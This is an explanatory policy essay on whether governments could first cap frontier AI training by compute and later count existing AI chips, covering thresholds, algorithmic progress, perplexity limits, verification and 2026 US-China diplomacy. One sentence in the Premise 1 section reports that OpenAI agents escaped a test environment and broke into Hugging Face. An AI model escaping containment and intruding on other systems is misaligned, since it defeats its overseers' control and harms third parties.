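# Limiting frontier AI training first and counting AI chips later: can a two-stage international agreement work?

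## Background: training runs, AI chips and the state of diplomacy

Most proposals for an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence focus on hardware. Building a model more capable than any before it takes a very large number of accelerators, processors specialised for AI work such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. Accelerators have to be manufactured, shipped, installed and supplied with electricity, whereas software and ideas can be sent across a border by email.

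Under the first stage of a two-stage agreement, governments would restrict new frontier training runs, the computations that produce the most capable models, but nobody would have to count the AI chips already in use. Under a second agreement, some time later, each state would declare how many AI chips it has, of which kinds and where, and open them to checking. Neither agreement exists as of December 2026. People disagree about whether anyone can check a limit on training while the chips that could be used to break it remain uncounted, and whether governments that already have the first agreement would go on to conclude the second.

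### What a training run is

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. For a language model, software runs text through the network, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. Later stages adjust the model further, for instance by rewarding good answers, and also use computing power.

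The usual measure of this work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. (A confusingly similar unit, FLOP/s, is a speed, operations per second, and describes a chip or a data centre rather than a model. Draft agreements differ on whether to limit only the total or the speed as well.)

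Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months for thirteen years, a 350-million-fold increase. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years over that time. Developers made up the difference by spending more to buy more chips, and a frontier training run now needs enough of them to fill a building.

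### From chips to training compute

Anyone who knows what hardware a developer used, and for how long, can work out the training compute:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful training work. It always falls well short of 100% because chips have to wait for data from memory or from each other, and machines break down.

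AI chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion is rough because it leaves out differences in memory and networking, but it lets analysts sensibly compare a stock of Huawei chips with a stock of Nvidia chips.

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, each delivering 10¹⁵ operations per second after accounting for utilisation, would perform 10¹⁹ operations per second. A hundred-day training run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so it would use 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single chip would need about 2,700 years for the same run. A thousand chips would need 2.7 years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish in ten days if they worked together as efficiently as the smaller cluster, which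 is unlikely.

The effective speed in this example is fairly high. An H100 reaches a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with coarse 8-bit numbers, so 10¹⁵ means 50% utilisation. With 16-bit numbers the peak is only about 10¹⁵, and at 40% utilisation the hundred-day run would take 250 days. An outsider who has counted the chips correctly can therefore still misjudge the total number of operations by a factor of two or three.

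How much this cluster matters depends on the threshold an agreement sets. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, lists four draft agreements whose bans begin at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The example cluster would pass the lowest threshold in 28 hours and the highest in a little over three years.

Regulators already use this kind of calculation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both the hardware-based method and a parameter-based one, which works from the model itself. The European Commission (2025) includes a hardware-based approach in its guidelines for general-purpose AI models. A developer can use either method, but a foreign government that suspects a secret run has no model to examine, so it has to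 make its estimate from chips and time.

The chips in a training run also have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them close together and connect them with very fast networking, which makes a large cluster conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten put the continuous power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts. That is roughly what eight thousand American homes use, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the operator has to remove. Sastry and colleagues warn that runs would be harder to detect if training across many sites became practical.

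Finding a data center doesn't show whether its chips are training a banned model or running finished models for customers, since the same chips can do both. Sastry and colleagues report that most AI computing goes to running finished models, though their figures come from company estimates from several years ago.

### Where the chips come from

Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC usually fabricates them with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins the two. The finished chips go into data centres, many of which belong to large cloud companies that rent out computing time to remote customers. China is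 trying to build its own supply chain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese firms had ordered few of the Nvidia H200s that the US allows them to buy under licence, and that Chinese chipmaking was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Activity, flow and stock

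An agreement about AI hardware can regulate the training done on chips, the flow of new chips from factories to buyers, or the stock of chips already sold, wherever they are now.

Governments have more experience controlling the flow of new AI chips than controlling training runs or existing chips. American export controls decide which new chips may go to China, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened them again, this time to address data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. Within the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government before a frontier training run and to report the location and computing power of their large clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. No government has committed to giving another government either kind of information.

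Of the three, the existing stock of chips is the hardest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten reach this conclusion by dividing enforcement along similar lines and asking what happens as a violation requires fewer chips. Inspectors with access to a known data centre can monitor it whatever its size and, as a last resort, cut its power. New chips come from so few factories that inspectors could follow each one to its destination, or governments could halt production. But owners of chips that have already left the factory may have resold them, moved them or rented them out, so a search has to start from whatever traces remain.

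Those traces are much fainter at smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs more cooling equipment than a building its size would normally have, and satellites can spot it. At 1,000, the rooftop equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred fit in a twelve-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, and that an owner who is trying to hide a site will make it harder to find. Sales records help somewhat, but they leave hundreds of thousands to millions of chips worldwide without a known owner.

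The order of regulation matters because training takes place on the existing stock of chips, and inspectors can check for banned training only on chips they know about. If nobody can find the hidden ones, as Koopmanschap and Barten put it, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show." Under their scheme, a state declares most of its existing chips when it joins, and inspectors search for whatever it left out. They have to do that search only once because they track new chips from then on. A two-stage agreement postpones the declaration. Unless the first agreement also covers the flow of new chips, every accelerator produced in the meantime adds to the stock that somebody will eventually have to count.

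Counting AI chips before limiting training has a drawback too. If states spend three years negotiating and carrying out the count, developers have three more years of unrestricted training. Whichever step comes first, the number of chips needed to reach a given capability keeps falling during any delay because algorithms improve.

### Where diplomacy stands

None of the international statements and understandings of 2026 limits training, and none requires anyone to count chips.

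The United States and China have come closest to a regular conversation. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Export controls on chips were not part of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ABC News reported that the summit produced "no major breakthroughs" (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The first session of the dialogue had taken place as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times (*China,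 US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue begins") that the two sides had set the next session for 27 November. In early December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was still unclear, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which drew on South China Morning Post reporting.

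Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. It's unclear how firm this agreement is. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"). The report adds that Xi and Joe Biden made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even a firm version of the new agreement would cover only how armies use AI, not how it is developed.

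Other governments have mostly limited themselves to principles. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that month that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, and that neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wanted it backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The participants discussed chips as something to share. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) described a proposal for regional pools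 of GPUs that would give poorer countries a basic level of computing power.

The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed in mid-November, is probably the document that comes closest to addressing the hardware. The signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In the terms above, this is a policy on the flow. China is outside the group, and its foreign ministry objected to closed blocs in the field.

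The near-term prospects for anything stronger look poor. Trump said at Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for slower frontier development, but senior Chinese AI figures rejected the idea at a recent forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. Gao left room for restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such restrictions depend on how a system behaves, so an inspector couldn't check compliance by counting chips or adding up FLOP.

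## Where to set a compute threshold and what counts towards it

The lowest threshold for a ban in the published drafts, 10²⁴ FLOP, would outlaw training runs of a size that Chinese and American companies were already carrying out in 2024. The highest, 10²⁷ FLOP, would have allowed every model with a public compute estimate until at least the summer of 2025.

The low figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that wants governments to halt work on AI smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let anyone train below 10²² FLOP without asking permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, show inspectors all the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese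 inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be banned. Post-training, meaning any training after a model's first general phase, would have a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP, and all further training of models older than the agreement would count as post-training. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level that would worry them with 2025 algorithms, to leave some margin for better algorithms.

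Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate three other drafts that give numerical thresholds: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Four more proposals in their review deal with verification and don't specify a threshold. Before *A Narrow Path*, Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote a treaty draft in 2023 based on a global ban above an agreed amount of compute.

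The compute thresholds already in law only trigger reporting and safety duties. In the European Union, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents. The American executive order that Trump revoked also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

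| Draft or law | Oversight starts (FLOP) | Ban starts (FLOP) | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴; post-training 10²³ | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10²⁵ | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban from 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Licence from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban from 10²⁰ |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | – |
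| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | None | – |

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, according to the figures Scher and colleagues use. Their draft would ban all three runs, along with those behind the rest of the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The other drafts would permit these three. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. That run exceeds the *Pause Button* limit and would need a licence from Miotti's or Aguirre's regulators. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at around 5 × 10²⁶, which is above the Californian threshold and half the level of the highest proposed ban. The strongest models of late 2026 may well have passed that level, but it's hard to tell because leading developers rarely publish their training compute.

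### Which operations count

A limit on total operations tracks the computation that goes into a model, but an outsider can't determine that total by inspecting a building. A cluster's speed is easier to estimate, using its chips and power supply. Scher and colleagues use both measures, banning training runs based on total operations and requiring monitoring for any cluster faster than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster below the monitoring threshold can't reach the size of a banned run in any useful time.

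The other speed limits give less protection. A cluster running at the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s ceiling in *A Narrow Path* would need a little over three years to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. At Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, it would need 116 days. Under Aguirre's limits, a developer could therefore break the training ban without exceeding the speed limit, so somebody would have to track the total compute used in training.

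Developers could also get around a threshold by training with 8-bit numbers. Chips process these faster than 16-bit numbers, so a rule that converted all operations to their 16-bit equivalent would undercount 8-bit training. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

The draft defines a training run broadly, as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). But its articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each be legal but together would come to nine times the limit. Inspectors could presumably refuse the later runs, since every run above 10²² FLOP needs their approval, but a developer who kept each run just below 10²² FLOP wouldn't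 need it.

California's compute threshold counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model is treated as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

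Synthetic data matters because of distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. MIRI's definition seems not to count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. The draft partly addresses this by limiting runs above 10²² to techniques on an approved list. The methods it defines include "data generation", so the supervising body could keep distillation off the list.

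That body could also exempt larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing, subject to an American or Chinese veto. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a looser version of the same article, *Article IV*. Its thresholds are identical, but a run is approved if the agency doesn't answer within 30 days, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer. Exemptions need a two-thirds vote. Under the paper's rules, by contrast, either the United States or China can stop any sizeable run in the world by withholding its approval.

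### Why the drafts leave running models alone

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a few are enough to run it. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) argues for limiting training because of this difference. To control how models are run, inspectors would have to find and monitor very small clusters. They would also have to judge what each model was doing, which is harder than noticing that someone is training a new one. Governments would face less opposition if the agreement left existing services alone, because people could keep the AI they already use.

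The exemption assumes that existing models aren't dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that current systems didn't obviously advance AI research enough to be a problem. By November 2026 OpenAI was reporting that its latest models had "meaningful design input from AI", in the words of The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. An agreement signed now would therefore still let people run models that can help with AI research. Models can also achieve more without new training if they get more computing time to work through a problem. Barnett accepts that either development could make it necessary to monitor how people use models, though he notes that the uses that need the most compute may only be possible on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

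### How a fixed threshold loses its grip

A given amount of compute produces a better model every year, because developers find better algorithms and prepare better data. Ho points out that gpt-oss-20b (2025) does much better than GPT-3 (2020) on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, although both were trained with the same amount of compute.

According to Barnett, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The 3 comes from a 2024 paper led by Ho, which covered the first, general phase of training between 2012 and 2023. The 60 comes from Aaron Scher, in the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took models from 2023 to 2025, found those that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and fitted a line for each level to the fall in compute over time. Averaging the lines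 with subjective weights gave a factor of about 60 a year, while the median line gave 16. Scher's forecast for the following year was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher included post-training, but Ho's older paper didn't. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach held the data and model size fixed and found an improvement of only about 1.6 times a year. Ho now suspects that most of the improvement comes from better data, which Gundlach's measurement leaves out.

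The evidence is also thin. Companies keep their compute figures secret, and models reach the top scores on benchmarks before anyone can measure a long trend. Some trend lines are fitted to only a handful of models, and Ho mentions one that implied a 30,000-fold improvement per year. His 2024 paper assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make its estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Ho's current best guess is a 10-fold improvement per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

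A third complication may help a training limit, because some efficiency gains seem to appear mainly in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, examined an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, its experiments and the wider literature could account for less than a hundredfold gain, and much of the rest seems to depend on scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, a ban on large runs would also deprive developers of some efficiency gains, and the capabilities achievable below the threshold would grow more slowly than past trends suggest. I wouldn't rely on this heavily, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the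 level at which MIRI's ban would apply, and better data would continue to help small runs.

MIRI's draft leaves a hundredfold gap between 10²² FLOP, where oversight starts, and 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban starts. Once the compute needed for a given capability has fallen a hundredfold, an unsupervised run can produce a model that would have required a banned run when the agreement was signed. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, this takes a little over four years. At a factor of 10 it takes two years, and at 60 about thirteen months. At Gundlach's figure of 1.6, it would take almost ten years.

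### Lowering the threshold or restricting research

The obvious response to improving methods is to lower the threshold. In MIRI's draft, the head of the supervising body can do this immediately in an urgent case, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. Supervising training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would give the body some idea of how fast methods were improving.

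As the threshold falls, it covers more ordinary work and inspectors have to monitor smaller clusters, which would also complicate any later count of chips. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They aren't sure anyone could monitor these computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

So they want to slow the progress itself, and their draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and faster AI chips. States would have to stop anyone in their territory from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. The main argument is that compute and algorithms both drive progress, so limiting only one leaves the other unrestricted. A single invention could also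 cause a sudden jump. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress, and a treaty body might get no warning of the next such invention. Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They cite as precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it. It is still unsettled whether this is constitutional when private researchers produce the information.

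Enforcement also looks difficult. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. That is a tenth of what MIRI's draft would allow without supervision, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to push the frontier would still need larger tests, which are easier to detect. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and guesses that criminal penalties would cut their combined effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. AI systems that do research would undo much of this advantage, because anyone can copy them and they are harder to find than people.

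### The perplexity proposal

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute went into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a middle option in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text held back from training. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

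GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower scores indicate more capable models. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The Free Press Journal reported that he expects more between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. Developers would agree on a limit and not go below it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example by finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

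A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a FLOP threshold, which is that more efficient training doesn't weaken it. If a developer finds a way to get the same loss from a tenth of the compute, the FLOP threshold becomes much less effective.

But perplexity covers only the first phase of training. Pachocki lists this among its weaknesses, Mint's *Explained* reported, because training a model to reason step by step greatly increases its abilities but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same score in OpenAI's own graph. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4 would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved in that time.

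Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tried to estimate the gap. Among reasoning models with public weights, capabilities at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading labs, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't confident that it does, especially if a cap pushed developers to put all their effort into the later phases.

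Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but writes that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for them. He points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

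Both men were writing about commitments between companies that can test their own models. A government looking for a secret run abroad can't test the model being trained. Even for a declared run, inspectors would need the model and an agreed test set, and labs currently use different test sets. Total training compute is a cruder measure, but it can include reinforcement learning, and inspectors can estimate it without the model.

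## The case for limiting training first and counting chips later

People who want to limit training worry mostly about models that nobody has built yet. A ban on new training runs above a compute threshold stops developers from making those models without affecting today's services. Counting all the world's AI chips wouldn't by itself stop a dangerous run.

A training ban is also easy to explain. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter called on labs to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* The request was clear, though the labs ignored it. Few companies train models at the frontier, and they can stop quickly when they want to. In 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI halted its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its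 new model Astra was extremely good at hacking.

A full count of chips would be slower and more intrusive than a limit on training. Governments would have to agree on which chips to include, how to describe them and who may look at them. They could hide chips at military and intelligence sites if the count left those sites out, but including them would show rivals where the sites are and how much computing power they have. The obvious precedent for limiting training first is the 1963 test ban, which restricted nuclear tests without counting existing warheads.

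### The nearest published proposals

No published proposal sets out exactly this sequence of a training limit followed by a count of existing chips. The closest is probably *The Scramble: getting in position to pace the frontier*, an essay whose author expects the decisive talks to resemble the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis more than a treaty conference. The essay notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. The author's plan begins with a scramble of two to four weeks, in which the American government settles on an interim deal with China to gain about three months. That deal might impose strict requirements on large data centres to delay the training of any model capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops better AI with little human help. Both sides would check compliance with methods they already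 trust, such as spies, satellites and inspections. Meanwhile, they would spend heavily on better verification for a durable deal with more countries.

A count of existing chips would fit into the durable deal, but the author doesn't propose one. The essay leaves open whether it would be dangerous for chips to pile up during the interim deal. The author does want researchers to have methods of accounting for chips through the supply chain ready for the scramble, so the first stage would include some information about the stock.

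Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 treaty draft puts the same idea in more legal form. Its compute cap would take effect sixty days after two states ratified it. The states would then negotiate "in good faith", with no deadline, over an agency to enforce the cap and rules for admitting independent evaluators to their territory. But the draft would also require every member to report the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced chips, so it postpones checking more than declaration. A first agreement of the kind discussed here would require less. The draft also goes further by banning the possession and use of models above the cap, as well as their development.

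*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, is a domestic plan, but it progresses most clearly from simple measures to difficult ones. The government would start by temporarily pausing improvements to frontier models, which it could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on running models for outside customers. The group regards this as a stopgap. Next, companies could resume some research under one of two rules. They might have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to published safety research, or they might have to do their AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. In the final stage, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps 1% a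 month.

None of these steps requires a count of the country's chips, because the American government can send auditors into its own companies. The group says an international version would be harder because the United States and China would have to agree on auditors, and without preparation each might have to shut down most of its GPUs for a while. They would also have to deal with "dark compute", which nobody monitors and which the group wants governments to start limiting now. Its plan therefore supports beginning with a simple pause, but not leaving hidden chips until later.

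*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), by a LessWrong author, describes a short scenario that begins after a warning shot, an alarming incident that falls short of disaster. The scenario combines methods a country can use alone with methods that need the other side's cooperation. josefely wrote it for people who want slower AI for ordinary reasons such as job losses, and says its main ideas come from academic papers. It illustrates how a slowdown might begin, but doesn't add independent support for this order of agreements.

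Two related plans start with different steps. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would first put outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinate companies in democracies and finally the whole world. He doesn't want to halt training. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of an interdisciplinary research group, describes a "hardwired pause" on frontier training. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Governments would deal with existing chips mainly by replacing them as they gradually go out of use.

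The case for going straight to a training limit depends on four premises.

### Premise 1: speed matters more than completeness

The leaders of both countries may want a deal only briefly. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security firm Gladstone AI, expect that moment to come after an "AI Chernobyl". In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris imagines 93 million people losing power for a month and two million dying, after which Trump meets Xi directly. He thinks a treaty would have no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. The interim deal in *The Scramble* avoids this by relying mainly on executive action, though a later president could abandon such a commitment as quickly as the first one made it. It's much harder to imagine a president opening military data centres to Chinese inspectors through executive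 action.

Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that alarm leads to agreement. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Trump and Xi met two months later and set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow down (The Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*). Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, attributes part of the reluctance to Chinese companies' belief, which policymakers seem to share, that the point at which AI rapidly improves itself is still a long way off. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, adds that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A sudden ban would freeze the ranking at the time it took effect.

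Defenders can reply that the Hugging Face break-in was nothing like the disaster Harris has in mind, and that a limit of a few months doesn't make anyone's position permanent. Chan also thinks shared fears of cyberattacks and runaway systems could give the two countries something to cooperate on. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a commentary for AI Frontiers, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that mass unemployment or rogue AI agents would cause turmoil everywhere, whichever country built the models. Each government would then have its own reasons to want the other to slow down.

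A rushed deal might also need tools that nobody has built. Jeremie Harris says the United States lacks the verification technology to be confident that China has stopped. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, warn that their preferred way of slowing AI research will be impossible without preparation now. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests crude measures such as unplugging the cables between racks of chips, but its author knows of no prototype that meets the essay's standards for checking them.

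*The Scramble* agrees that preparation matters but disagrees about what to prepare. It argues that governments won't trust an elaborate new system on the first day of a crisis, so researchers should work on tools that officials could use immediately and leave the rest until the interim deal has given them more time. This seems right if the crisis comes suddenly. If governments have a couple of years' warning, they have much less reason to accept a cruder agreement.

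### Premise 2: each side knows the other's main laboratories

A training limit can begin without a worldwide search. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and their main competitors are well known, and *The Scramble* assumes that only a few data centres could train a model capable of recursive self-improvement. Choussat and Khoja propose putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the frontier companies, which they think would need no new technology.

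A government that intended to cheat could do the work somewhere else. *The Scramble* expects an American president to ask, among other things, whether China could be hiding large data centres. Inspectors at a well-known company can establish what it is doing, but not whether anyone else is doing the same work.

The usual reply is that a secret project would have to be enormous. The hardwired pause proposal estimates that training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Throughout that time, the project's operators would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else, such as serving customers. This reply is weaker against a party that only wants to catch up with the frontier or go slightly past it, because that would take fewer chips.

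Choussat and Khoja make the strongest case for acting immediately, but they don't rely on size alone or think it's safe to ignore the chips outside known laboratories. They want the leading chip producers to hand over detailed records of production and sales, which inspectors would compare with the computing power at the visible projects. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check. Because the information would come from suppliers rather than from armies declaring their data centres, governments could probably arrange this partial count of existing chips faster than a full declaration.

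### Premise 3: a short limit needs less assurance than a long one

A cheater could make only limited progress in three months. The risk to the United States depends on how long China would need to reach the level at which American companies had stopped. *The Scramble* gives a guess of 10 to 14 months, and the AI Futures Project estimates about a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind at present, but 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The catch-up estimates are longer than the current gap because Chinese developers now learn from American models and methods, and they would have less to learn from if the Americans stopped.

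Suppose China needs a year to catch up with the United States and completely ignores a three-month limit. When the limit expires, China is still nine months behind the point where the Americans stopped. An American president could accept that risk with fairly weak monitoring, but a five-year limit with the same monitoring would be reckless.

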